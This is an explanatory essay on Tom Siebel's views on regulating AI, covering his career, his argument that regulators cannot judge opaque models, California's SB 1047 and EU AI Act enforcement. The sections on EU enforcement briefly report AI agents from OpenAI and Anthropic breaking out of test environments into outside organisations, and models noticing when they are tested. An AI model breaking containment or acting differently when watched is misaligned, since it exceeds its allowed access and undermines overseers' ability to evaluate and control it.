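# Tom Siebel on Government Regulation of AI

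## Who Siebel is and how his view became public

Tom Siebel is an American software entrepreneur and the founder, chairman and chief executive of C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses and governments. He thinks AI needs laws, but that no public agency can look inside an AI model and establish that it is safe. He would therefore have legislatures outlaw particular harmful uses of AI and leave prosecutors and courts to punish offenders. "We don't need new agencies," he told Fortune magazine in September 2024. "Pass some laws" (Confino, *Tom Siebel*, 2024).

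Siebel's position in the debate is slightly unusual. He was asking for AI regulation in 2020, two years before ChatGPT made the subject popular, but by 2024 he was calling the oversight board in a California AI safety bill "just whacked".

### From Oracle to C3 AI

Siebel took a history degree at the University of Illinois, then studied business and computer science there, working on the theory of relational databases, which hold information in linked tables. He joined Oracle, the database company, when it had 20 or 30 employees, as he recalled in a filmed conversation with former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. In 1993 he founded Siebel Systems, whose software helps companies keep track of their sales and customers. Oracle bought it in 2005 for $5.85 billion, according to *Tom Siebel, CEO of C3.ai, discusses failure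 and the future* (Kahn, 2020). By then Siebel had worked in software for more than two decades, and in 2009 he started another company, C3 AI.

C3 AI went public in December 2020 at a value of more than $10 billion. In February 2025 an autoimmune attack on his optic nerves left Siebel blind, and that September Stephen Ehikian replaced him as chief executive. C3 AI (2026) announced that Siebel had resumed the post on 8 May 2026, with his sight still impaired but improving. The same announcement reported revenue of $250.3 million and an operating loss of $498.5 million for the year to April 2026. Constellation Research's *C3.ai's Siebel returns as CEO* pointed out that revenue in the last quarter of that year was less than half what it had been a year earlier. It named Palantir, which also sells data software to governments and large companies, as the main rival.

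C3 AI sells what it calls "enterprise AI", mostly programs that forecast something a large organisation needs to know. The typical case is predictive maintenance, where the software learns from sensor readings, operating logs and old repair notes what tends to come before a breakdown, then flags the part likely to fail next. Siebel told investors in C3 AI's *AI Q1 2024 Earnings Call* (2023) that the oil company Shell monitors almost 20,000 pieces of equipment this way. The US Air Force started with one radar aircraft in 2017, extended the system to more than a dozen other types, and in 2023 made it the official system for all its predictive maintenance.

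In March 2023 C3 AI added a generative product that answers questions about a customer's business in ordinary prose. The company's platform takes in the customer's documents and data, and a separate model maps how they relate and stores the result in a database. An outside large language model, which C3 AI did not train, handles the wording of the question and the answer. In September 2023 customers could choose among GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and several others, and switch between them.

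Government is a large part of C3 AI's business. In the company's *AI Q4 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), Siebel said that oil and gas made up 34% of bookings, the value of newly signed contracts, in the year to 30 April 2023. "Federal, defense, aerospace" came second with 29%. (Later in the call he gave the same 29% for the federal sector alone, so the government share is a bit uncertain.) In Runtime's *C3 AI's Tom Siebel, on a troubling AI request from DC*, an interviewer suggested that more than half of his customers were federal, state or local governments or companies close to defence, and Siebel did not dispute it. Siebel doubts that government officials can understand an AI model, though they work for some of his best customers.

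### Three ways to regulate AI

People arguing about AI law tend to confuse what the state examines with when it intervenes. Separate names for three approaches help avoid this.

Review before release means that a public body must examine or license an AI model before anyone may sell or publish it. A drug manufacturer, for example, must submit its trial results and wait for permission to sell a medicine. Rules on uses forbid or limit particular things that people do with AI, whichever model they use. A ban on holding a phone while driving is one such rule, since it applies to every phone and takes none off the market. Enforcement after the fact means that a prosecutor or an injured party takes legal action against someone who has already broken the law. For example, a person can sue a newspaper for libel, although no official reads the newspaper before it is printed.

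A legislature could both ban a use of AI and make sellers prove in advance that their products will not be used for it. Siebel favors rules on uses, enforced after the fact, with no review before release.

Self-interest may well play a part in Siebel's view, but it would explain his dislike of a general AI inspectorate better than his dislike of a law aimed at a handful of frontier developers. A review of only frontier models, the largest and most capable general models of their time, would fall on the companies whose models C3 AI plugs into its products, and would affect C3 AI indirectly. Rules on uses would affect C3 AI directly, because it sells applications. It offered more than 40 of them in 2023, many of which need models fitted to a single customer's data, so a review of every AI product would be a serious burden. Siebel had that broad kind of review in mind when he spoke to Runtime.

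### What he said in 2020

On 20 October 2020, Fortune released an episode of *Leadership Next*, its podcast with business leaders, with Siebel as the guest. "If government does not regulate, we will be sorry," he said, as Moore (2020) reported in *This A.I. CEO says if governments don’t regulate technology, we will live*. He added that he wasn't "really a big government guy". He said AI could create "goodness and light" or make the world "a very scary place". He worried about AI applied to people, a use he thought would inevitably spread. He feared it would introduce bias or worsen existing bias, and do harm in criminal punishment and military action. He was enthusiastic about AI in health care and retail.

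Seven weeks later, a few hours after C3 AI's shares began trading, he talked to Kahn, also of Fortune. He said the incoming Biden administration should set guidelines for AI companies, particularly on ethics. His main example was social media, which he said was using AI "to, I think, enormous social detriment". He thought government should step in on mental illness among the young, political polarisation and disinformation. He also wanted regulation of how companies use personally identifiable information to train AI software.

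He also asked the new administration to commit more resources to AI for the military and the intelligence services. "Make no mistake, we're at war with China in artificial intelligence," he said. C3 AI already had major contracts with the Air Force and the defence contractor Raytheon, and Siebel had no objection to military work as long as a human remained "in the loop". He didn't think companies could meet their own duties by appointing an AI ethics officer, which he called "a cop-out". He said the chief executive, the management team and the board had to take responsibility for the problem.

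In his 2020 remarks, Siebel already raised much of what he would later want to outlaw, including the misuse of personal data and the damage done by social media. He said very little about how to regulate it. He asked for "guidelines" at one point and regulation at another, and in both articles he took no side on new agencies or inspecting models. So it seems wrong to treat his attack on the California bill four years later as a reversal, because a person can want regulation and still object to one design for it. The 2020 remarks don't have enough detail to show whether he already held that objection or formed it only when politicians began to propose actual regulators.

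### The later statements, and how much weight they can bear

From 2023 the occasions come closer together:

- 2 May 2023: a session at EmTech Digital, a technology conference, which the programme lists as MIT Technology Review's *Regulating Success* (2023).
- 12 September 2023: a television interview, written up in Fox Business' *CEO backs Gov. Newsom's 'unusual' executive order to study AI's risk*. The date is the one in C3 AI's list of its news coverage.
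- 21 September 2023: a panel of the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of members of the US Congress, noted in Akin Gump's *Congressional AI Caucus Convenes Panel on Advancing AI* (2023).
- October 2023: an interview with Fortune India.
- 8 November 2023: a summit in San Francisco, covered in Axios' *C3.ai's Siebel says AI will anoint new tech giants* (2023).
- April 2024: the interview with Runtime, a newsletter on business technology.
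- 2024: a video clip from the New York Stock Exchange, NYSE's *C3.ai Founder & CEO Tom Siebel on the Need for AI Regulation* (2024).
- 20 September 2024: the interview with Confino in Fortune.

The Runtime interview is undated, but excerpts from it ran in Runtime's *Washington wanted C3 AI to find "extremists"*. The same issue reported that Microsoft launched its small language model Phi-3 that Tuesday, which was 23 April 2024.

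Most of these were short. The EmTech session had a 25-minute slot, the Axios article is a few paragraphs long, and Runtime edited and condensed its conversation. Siebel speaks in vivid, sweeping terms, and a phrase such as "pass some laws" leaves open most of what a legislator would have to decide. He was answering questions aloud, so small differences in wording between interviews shouldn't carry much weight.

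Three of the most useful pieces come from Fortune, so its coverage needs a separate caution. Confino disclosed in 2024 that Alan Murray, the former chief executive of Fortune Media, sat on C3 AI's board. Murray had also interviewed Siebel as co-host of the October 2020 podcast. The disclosure doesn't include the date he joined the board, so it doesn't show whether he was already a member at the time of the interview. Confino's own article was not especially favourable to the company, since it included a rebuttal from the office of the bill's sponsor.

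AI regulation did not come up on two calls that Siebel held with C3 AI's investors in 2023, although governments took up AI in earnest that year. One call was on 31 May, four weeks after EmTech, and the other was on 6 September, six days before the date of the Fox video. Analysts asked about pricing, the length of sales cycles, profit margins and the Air Force. The omission suggests that neither Siebel nor the analysts expected AI law to affect the company's results soon, but it is weak evidence because listed companies usually deal with regulatory risk in their written filings.

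He did talk to investors about the dangers of large language models, as reasons to buy from C3 AI. On the September call he listed invented answers, leaks of confidential data, new openings for cyber-attack and liability for infringing intellectual property. He said ordinary chatbots can't show users where an answer came from, while C3 AI's product links to the source. In May he had called the product "hallucination free". His claim about sources is compatible with his argument that AI models are inexplicable, because a link shows which document an answer rests on but not how the language model turned that document into a sentence. His case against inspectors concerns how the model produces its answers.

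The conversation with Rice for the Hoover Institution is more recent and much longer than any of the interviews. Siebel says in it that he woke up blind on about 17 February, "almost a year ago", which places the recording in early 2026. The introduction calls him chief executive, so the institution probably published the conversation after he returned to the post in May.

Siebel makes limited government a main theme. He credits American success to religious freedom, republican government, individual liberty, public education and government restraint: "we keep government in its place, let people do what they want". He also presents AI as something for government to buy. He puts the federal budget at seven or eight trillion dollars, with about one trillion for defence and the rest for benefit programmes, which leaves out interest on the debt. Generative AI, he says, could deliver better benefits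 at a fraction of the cost and with far less fraud. He expects the larger gain to come when billions of people can use smartphones to ask a language model, in their own language, how to drill a well or handle a breech birth. He foresees prosperity that is "unimaginable and magical".

Regulating AI does not come up in the film. Rice asked Siebel for his greatest hopes and then whether he saw any warning signs. He answered only the first part, apart from a passing mention of the "demons" that other people associate with the technology, and she did not press him on the second. His silence doesn't show that he had stopped worrying, because the film belongs to a series about American achievement and the two are old friends with institutional ties. Rice directs the Hoover Institution and was on C3 AI's board in 2021, according to C3 AI's *How Tech’s Acceleration Impacts Geopolitics and National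 Security* (2021). Siebel is a director of the Hoover Institution, according to his biography in EnterpriseDB's *Retraining the Workforce for the AI Economy*.

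## Why he thinks regulators cannot judge AI models

Siebel made his case against AI inspectors piecemeal, in interviews between April 2023 and September 2024. It depends mostly on his claim that nobody can explain how the models work. He also argued that there are too many models to inspect, that reviewing even one would take far too long, and that the people who write the rules don't understand the subject.

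### Models that their own makers cannot explain

If experienced data scientists with doctorates from the best universities cannot work out how their own model works, Siebel asked Confino, "How is this government bureaucrat going to figure out how it works?" He called the models "inexplicable". According to Axios, he had said at the San Francisco summit ten months earlier that it was "crazy" to ask regulators to review gigantic programs that their creators can't fully explain.

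Siebel doesn't think this is true of all AI. In an April 2023 interview, SiliconANGLE's *C3 AI’s Tom Siebel sees power and peril*, he said that developers can make their models explainable if they stick to "supervised and unsupervised learning", but that deep learning, neural networks and large language models become "unexplainable". In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that people have labelled, such as pump sensor readings marked by whether the pump later failed. In unsupervised learning, it looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

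That distinction is imprecise, because developers also train many neural networks on labelled examples. He probably meant the difference between small, simple models and very large ones. A simple model might predict pump failures by adding up points for temperature, vibration and age, and an engineer can see how many points came from each. A large language model computes its answer using billions of numbers, called weights, that were adjusted during training. The developer can inspect every weight but may still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

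So "we don't know how they work" is only partly true. Computer scientists know the general method well. Siebel himself recommended Stephen Wolfram's book about ChatGPT to Runtime because, he said, it "really does explain how these learning models work". But nobody can yet fully explain how a model produces a particular output, although researchers can trace parts of the process. Many experts agree with Siebel on this. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called parts of AI models a "black box", as Confino noted.

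In the same SiliconANGLE interview, Siebel allowed an exception. He said a neural network that distinguishes a MiG, a Russian fighter, from a Boeing 737 is "going to be OK", because its makers can "mathematically demonstrate the results". For example, if the network correctly identifies 9,990 of 10,000 aircraft photographs that people have already labeled, its makers know roughly how often it will be wrong on similar photographs, even if they don't know what in the images it relies on. Siebel saw "real problems" only where such models interact with people and society.

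The exception weakens his argument more than he seems to have noticed. If test results are enough to justify trusting the aircraft network, an official with a good test can judge a model without explaining it. The disagreement is then about how much testing can show. Siebel gave Runtime one reason to doubt it, that generative AI does not return the same answer every time, but a tester can deal with that by asking the same question a few hundred times. A harder problem, which he didn't raise, is that a general model has no fixed list of jobs to test, unlike the aircraft network, which has only one.

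### An FDA for algorithms

Siebel told Runtime that it would be "impossible" for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether manufacturers may sell new medicines, to inspect the "millions of algorithms" generated every year. He was attacking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had asked Congress for a licensing agency.

Siebel's estimate of millions of algorithms is plausible if "algorithm" means any trained model. His business may have shaped the estimate, since a single customer like Shell can easily need many small models to monitor its equipment. No agency could examine them all, but a regulator can exempt most of the products it oversees from review. The FDA lets manufacturers sell many low-risk medical devices, such as sticking plasters, without reviewing them first, and SB 1047, the California bill that Siebel attacked in 2024, covered only models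 that cost more than $100 million to train.

The FDA has also been inspecting algorithms for years. In the United States, software that reads medical scans generally counts as a medical device, and by 2025 the agency's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices had more than 1,000 entries. Most of these devices, like the aircraft network, do a narrow job, and a doctor can check their answers. Siebel is therefore wrong to call such inspection "impossible" for narrow AI. The list is much weaker evidence that an agency could do the same for a chatbot.

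Siebel told Confino in the Fortune interview that developers would have to submit their models for review and keep detailed logs of training and testing, and that this would slow research. He thought the California board would need "approximately forever" to decide that a model was safe, and added, "We're going to criminalize science."

Siebel's "forever" follows from his claim that nobody can explain an AI model. If a board had to explain a model before approving it, the review would never end. If the board only had to run tests, the wait would depend on the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs such tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 frontier systems in two years. The institute doesn't license anything, and measuring what a model can do is a smaller task than declaring it safe, but its pace suggests that a review based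 on tests would not take forever.

### The people who write the rules

Siebel said in a September 2023 television interview that many new AI policies were "just kind of crazy" and came from people with "no understanding of what they're talking about", according to Fox Business. He gave a specific example a few weeks later in Fortune India's *For All Its Merits, AI Has a Darker Side* (2023), describing the EU's proposed AI law as a 58-page document "nearly incomprehensible even to those proficient in the field". He expected its vagueness to cause years or decades of litigation.

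It isn't clear which text he meant, but it can't have been the final EU AI Act, which the EU adopted later, in 2024. The European Commission's 2021 proposal runs to 108 pages in English, including its explanatory memorandum and budget statement. By the time he spoke, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had each produced an amended version. He may have read only part of one of these, or a summary.

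The quotation is also a bit suspect. As printed, Siebel says it is "evident" that the document's writers "have fully comprehended the complexities", which makes sense only if a "not" is missing. Another of his answers ends with "Let me know if you find this version helpful", which is what a chatbot adds after editing a draft, so the interview probably went through one before publication. The general complaint fits what he said elsewhere, but the exact wording may not be his.

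Siebel trusted officials to study the dangers of AI, but not to rule on a particular model. He spent most of the same Fox interview praising an order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, which told the state to study the risks and benefits of generative AI. Siebel called it "cogent, thoughtful, concise" and pointed out that it placed no regulation on AI companies.

Bad drafting is a real risk, but it is a weak argument against inspectors in particular, because the same legislators would write the laws Siebel prefers.

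### One model under SB 1047

Siebel attacked SB 1047's board while the bill was on Newsom's desk. Readers can check his description against the text that had just passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

Suppose a company plans to spend $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bill would cover the model because it exceeds both thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million at market prices for rented computing power. The bill would not cover a $90 million model, however dangerous it was. A firm like C3 AI that builds the finished model into its own software would not count as a developer unless it spent more than $10 million retraining the model.

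The company's duties then run roughly as follows:

- Before training, it must secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy it controls. It must also write a safety plan that sets out how it will test for "critical harm". That means, for example, mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It publishes the plan after blacking out trade secrets and dangerous details.
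- Before release, it must test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It may not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remains.
- Within 30 days after release, and every year from then on, a senior executive must send a signed statement of compliance to the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer.
- Every year from 2026, it must hire an independent auditor to check that it has met these duties.
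- If a safety incident occurs, such as the theft of the model's weights, it has 72 hours to tell the Attorney General.

The Attorney General can see the full safety plan and audit report on request, and can sue. If a violation causes injury or damage, or puts public safety in imminent danger, the penalty can reach 10% of the cost of the computing power, here $15 million. For a later violation it can reach 30%, or $45 million.

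The Board of Frontier Models has nine members, including specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, two academics who work on AI, and someone from the AI industry. Another state agency writes the audit rules, the safety guidance and each year's new computing thresholds, and the board approves them. The bill has no provision for the board to examine models.

Under the bill as Siebel described it, a company that had trained the same model would hand it over with its logs and wait while the board tried to establish that it was safe. Since nobody can explain the model, the board would never finish its review, leaving the company without a release date.

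A spokesman for Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told Confino that developers would not need approval from the board or any other regulator. He said the bill "simply requires that developers self-report" to the Attorney General. The bill's text confirms that they would not need approval, and the first compliance statement was not due until after release. But he understated the bill, which also required audits, prohibited some releases, and allowed the Attorney General to ask a court to block a release.

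Siebel was partly right about the logs, since the bill required records of tests, though not of the whole training process. He was wrong about criminalising science, because the bill as passed provided only for civil penalties. Earlier versions required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, a crime, but the legislature removed that requirement in August 2024. His description of the board also fits an earlier draft better. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a state entity that would "oversee the development of these models". Siebel may have been working from an old draft, or from someone's account of one.

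The final bill was quite close to the kind of enforcement he favours, because it relied on an existing law officer and the ordinary courts. A court could have decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care without anyone having to explain a neural network. It would have considered how good the developer's safety plan was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of similar developers.

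Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, nine days after Fortune published the interview, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed. His main objection was that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. This objection is closer to Siebel's preference for rules on uses than to his claim that inspectors can't understand models.

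A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models at release, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 has no compulsory audit or shutdown requirement, and it doesn't create a Board of Frontier Models, so California has no body of the kind Siebel objected to.

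### Judging a model from the outside

Siebel's example of the FDA is awkward because the agency approves drugs even when nobody can explain how they work. It approved lithium for mania in 1970 on evidence from patients, and psychiatrists still can't say for certain how the drug steadies mood. In general, the manufacturer runs the trials, and the agency checks the results, the methods and the factory.

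An AI regulator could work in much the same way. It could study how a model behaves, for instance by asking it for help with a weapon or seeing whether it breaks into a practice computer network. It could also review the developer's own test results and check procedures, such as who has access to the weights and what would make the company shut the model down. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people among the subjects the institute tests. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds monitoring a model in use and investigating incidents after its release.

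None of this would "ensure" that a model is safe, which is the standard Siebel set when he told Confino "there's no way". The FDA doesn't meet that standard for drugs either. It weighs a drug's benefits against its harms, and sometimes withdraws a drug years after approving it.

The comparison with medicine does make AI testing look more reliable than it is. Regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions and doses, whereas people use a general model in ways its testers never thought of. Although a successful break-in shows that a model can break in, a failed one may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. Unlike a medicine, a model can also notice that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly suspect when this is happening, which supports some of Siebel's doubt about what an inspector could learn.

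Courts would face the same difficulty in judging AI models. One of the laws Siebel wants would ban publishing models that could facilitate crimes, and a judge could hardly apply it without evidence of what a model can do.

### What the European Commission can do, and has done

The EU has gone further than California. Its AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing general models, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on those models through its AI Office. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, and ask for a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines, which the legal blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts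 at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

Siebel would call the EU AI Office's power to evaluate models impossible to use. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can use this power when written answers are not enough, or when its scientific advisers raise an alert about a serious risk. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and they can ask for source code and access to the running model.

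So far the Commission has used only the power to demand information. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported the first requests in September. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) recounted that Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients in October. During tests that summer, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In early December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

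The requests deal with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether the models run in environments they can't break out of. An official can judge the answer without knowing why a network produced a given output. But the developers had far better access to these models than any official and still failed to contain them, which somewhat supports Siebel's comparison between the expert and the bureaucrat.

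EU regulators have more expert help than Siebel's view of them as bureaucrats suggests. The European Commission has recruited a panel of 60 independent experts, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, to advise on risks and evaluation methods. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. A better reason for doubt is the size of the unit that evaluates models. It had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and it has to deal with some of the richest companies in the world.

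The Commission's immediate obstacle, however, is legal. The Act exempts research, and both break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. For now, Siebel's forecast of long arguments over vague wording looks more accurate than his claim that officials would have no way to examine a model.

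## Which uses of AI he would outlaw

Siebel sorts uses of AI mainly by whether the AI makes predictions about machines or people. At EmTech in May 2023, he said he saw no ethical problem when the data are pressures, temperatures and speeds, as when C3 AI's software warns Shell that equipment on an offshore rig is about to fail. But when AI meets sociology, he said, "it gets pretty slippery, pretty fast". Hi-Network's *Q&A* (2023) reprints excerpts from the session.

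This places C3 AI's best-known product among the safe uses, but the distinction is less clear than he makes it sound. One use he recommended to Runtime is software that helps call-centre staff answer questions about the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. He said these calls averaged 41 minutes and that probably 80% of the answers were wrong. This software applies AI to people, and a mistake could leave a family without its doctor. He seems to be worried more narrowly about software that scores individuals or steers their behaviour.

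### The harms he names

Siebel has criticized social media most harshly, telling EmTech that it "may be the most destructive invention in the history of mankind". Social media platforms use AI software that learns what keeps people watching and picks each user's next post or video. Siebel said this software addicts people by regulating the release of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, and causes depression, suicide and body-image problems, particularly among young women. He called the harm "documented", which overstates the evidence. Many studies link heavy use to poor mental health in teenage girls, but a committee of the US National Academies concluded in December 2023 that the research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population.

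Siebel wants AI to predict disease, but he worries about misuse of the predictions. If researchers combine a whole country's medical records and genomes, a model could predict who will develop which disease within five years. Suppose it gives a healthy woman of 40 a 70% chance of diabetes. Her doctor could treat her early, but her insurer could also raise her premium. Siebel said at EmTech that anyone who doubted this would happen should "get over it, because it will." He doesn't trust governments any more than insurers. In the Fortune India interview, he said a public health service could ration care by putting a patient in a queue that lasts "forever".

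He also expects the United States to copy what he calls social scoring in China. He told Fox Business that AI would help decide who may vote, board a plane, buy insurance or attend college. His description of China is loose. The country has no single national score for individuals, but its courts keep a blacklist of people who ignore judgments, and those people can't buy plane tickets.

Criminal justice frightens him too, especially software that predicts who is likely to become a criminal. C3 AI works close to this area. C3 AI's *California Law Enforcement Agencies Accelerate Investigations with Advanced Analytics* describes a product that combines the records of 16 police agencies in one California county so that officers can search them together. Searching case files is different from predicting crimes, so Siebel isn't contradicting himself. Still, a combined file on everyone the police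 have dealt with is what somebody would need to build the thing he fears. (It may not be much use yet. Forbes reported in 2025 that San Mateo County had spent $12 million on C3 AI's system and that officers, three years in, said they hadn't seen the benefits.)

Loss of privacy makes most of these harms possible, since all the scoring depends on personal data. Siebel thinks companies will keep gathering the data whatever anyone does, and told Runtime that the law can only stop particular uses of it. He also fears for elections, because the same data help companies manipulate voters and he expects people to become unable to tell real news from fake.

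Every item on this list involves a person, company or government doing something bad with AI, rather than an AI system acting against its makers' wishes. This fits his doubts about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. He told Fortune India in 2023 that he was "not a big believer" in it and didn't expect it soon. By early 2026 he was telling Rice, in the Hoover Institution film, that computer science might have seen as much innovation in one year as in the previous sixty, but he spoke there only of what people would do with the technology.

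The omission matters for his remedy because a law against harmful uses needs a user to prosecute. For example, nobody intended the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of summer 2026. A ban on publishing dangerous models would not cover them either, because they happened during tests.

### Two requests he says he refused

Siebel tells two stories about government work that C3 AI turned down. Both are his own accounts, and he names no official in either.

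In one, the Under Secretary of the Army asked for a personnel system covering about 1.5 million people, including reserves, that would decide whom to assign to a post and whom to promote. Siebel replied that C3 AI could build it in six months but that it was "a really bad idea". Whatever the question, he said, the answer would be "white, male, went to West Point", the Army's officer academy. He told EmTech that this happened in 2020 or 2021, under the previous administration, which ended in January 2021. A year after EmTech he told Runtime the same story but declined to name the service.

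His reasoning about bias is sound. A model trained on past promotions learns what promoted officers had in common, and deleting the columns for sex and race doesn't solve the problem. The Army opened infantry posts to women only in 2016, for example, so a model that learned to favour long infantry service would favour men even without data on sex. Siebel also had a more worldly reason, telling the Under Secretary that they would end up on the front page of The New York Times and then in front of Congress, "and I'm not going with you".

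The other request came in a senior official's office in Washington. In the EmTech version, the official handed the meeting over to an adviser with a doctorate in behavioural psychology, and her third question was whether C3 AI's system could identify "extremists" in the US population. Siebel asked himself what an extremist was, "maybe a white male Christian?", and said he was the wrong person to talk to. The Runtime version leaves out the adviser, and the question seems to come from the official, but the main point is the same. Nobody had defined "extremist", so whoever was in power could have chosen the targets.

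Siebel guessed that "the next guy in the door said yes". If so, one supplier's refusal protects nobody, which is a good argument for a law but a weaker one for the enforcement he prefers. He would leave prosecutions to the Justice Department, which is part of the federal government, and the federal government is the customer in both stories. Citizens could sue, but only if they found out they were on a list.

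C3 AI may also find it harder to refuse in future. 24/7 Wall St.'s *C3.ai CEO Siebel declares C3 Code the company's only product* (2026) reported in December that the company now sells one tool, which customers use to build their own AI applications. C3 AI could turn down the Army by declining to write the program, but it would need contract terms and a way to check compliance to control what customers write for themselves. Runtime had asked Siebel whether C3 AI prohibits the use of its technology for facial recognition or weapons targeting. He answered with the personnel story and didn't say whether it does.

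### The order he praised

Governor Newsom's executive order N-12-23 of September 2023 (State of California, *Executive order*, 2023) dealt with the government's own use of AI. It gave state agencies 60 days to report on the best uses and the risks of generative AI and to list every high-risk use they already had. It also told them to study threats to the energy grid, write buying guidelines by January 2024, and set up protected environments for trying out AI tools.

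The Fox host was surprised that a chief executive would praise people who might one day regulate him. But Siebel was right that the order put no rules on AI companies, since every duty in it falls on a state agency. He liked the idea of officials learning about the risks and using AI for work such as flood and wildfire control.

The order was not entirely harmless to companies that sell to the state, and C3 AI has government customers. It required agencies to rewrite their contract terms by January 2025 based on what they had learned. Morgan Lewis' *Governor Newsom Issues Executive Order on Use, Procurement, and Development* (2023) warned clients that the studies, which Siebel had welcomed as an alternative to regulation, would probably become the basis for rules on private business. In March 2026 Newsom signed a second order, N-5-26, which builds on the first. Baker Botts' *California publishes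 executive order on AI* predicts that the second order will lead to binding requirements on companies.

Two weeks after the first order, Siebel told the Congressional AI Caucus panel that safe AI needed "straightforward legislation", according to Akin Gump. The firm's summary gives no detail of what he meant.

### From banning uses to banning models

He has described the legislation in at least three ways. The earliest is in TechRadar's *AI systems are a threat, but not the way Elon Musk claims*, an undated interview from about 2019, judging by its mention of C3's roughly ten years of work on its platform. He wanted governments to write standard terms of use for personal data and to prosecute companies that broke them. Even before his 2020 calls for regulation, he thought it "just crazy" to have agencies regulate AI algorithms. His reason was that nobody can say when an ordinary algorithm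 becomes AI, but a statute about AI models would also have to define that.

In April 2024 he told Runtime that the law should forbid using data to perpetuate social bias, spread a public health hazard or interfere in democratic processes. Five months later, according to Confino, he wanted to restrict AI models themselves, making it illegal to publish any that could facilitate crimes, cause large-scale health hazards, interfere in democratic processes or collect personal information about users. The Justice Department and the existing courts would enforce the ban.

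The change is large. Read literally, Siebel's version would make it illegal to publish a small model that was trained for $50,000 and writes fluent business emails, because a fraudster could use it to impersonate a bank. SB 1047, which he attacked in the same interview, would not have covered a model that cheap to train. His version would also outlaw Llama 2, one of the models that C3 AI offered its customers in 2023, and any model behind a service that asks users for their names.

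To convict a publisher, a prosecutor would have to test what the model could do, much as an agency would. Careful companies would hire their own testers and lawyers before each release, but no official could tell them they had passed. That might slow research more than the board Siebel objected to.

In Siebel's defense, "could" is Confino's paraphrase, and Siebel was talking to a reporter, not drafting a bill. Courts also have long experience with products that have both good and bad uses. In 1984 the US Supreme Court let Sony keep selling video recorders, although some buyers used them to copy films illegally, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. A court also has an easier job than an inspector, since it hears one dispute about one alleged harm and can often decide it from results. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California, a job applicant says that Workday's screening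 software discriminates against older people, among others. The judge can compare how often the software rejects older and younger applicants without knowing how it reaches its scores. Nor do courts have to examine millions of models, since most never harm anyone enough to end up in court.

This seems right for hiring, lending and insurance, where each harm is limited and a court can order compensation. It works badly for a model that helps someone start an epidemic. Siebel's list includes large-scale health hazards, and for those the law has to apply before the harm occurs, which brings back the problem of judging what a model might do.

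The EU has just tried a narrower kind of "could" law. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems designed for this purpose and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists safeguards that include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and screening user requests. A judge can find out whether a company did these things. Siebel could adopt this drafting without giving up anything important, though he would have to write a separate ban for each harm.

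### Erasure within a day, or jail

Siebel's most specific proposal concerns the right to be forgotten. He told Runtime that when someone asks a social media company to forget them, it should delete all their records within 24 hours. If it doesn't, he said, "put the CEO in jail". He thought one example would be enough to make every other company comply.

European law is slower and milder. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, a company normally has a month to answer an erasure request and can take two more if the case is complex. It can refuse some requests, for instance to protect free expression or keep legally required records. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California gives companies 45 days, which they can extend by another 45.

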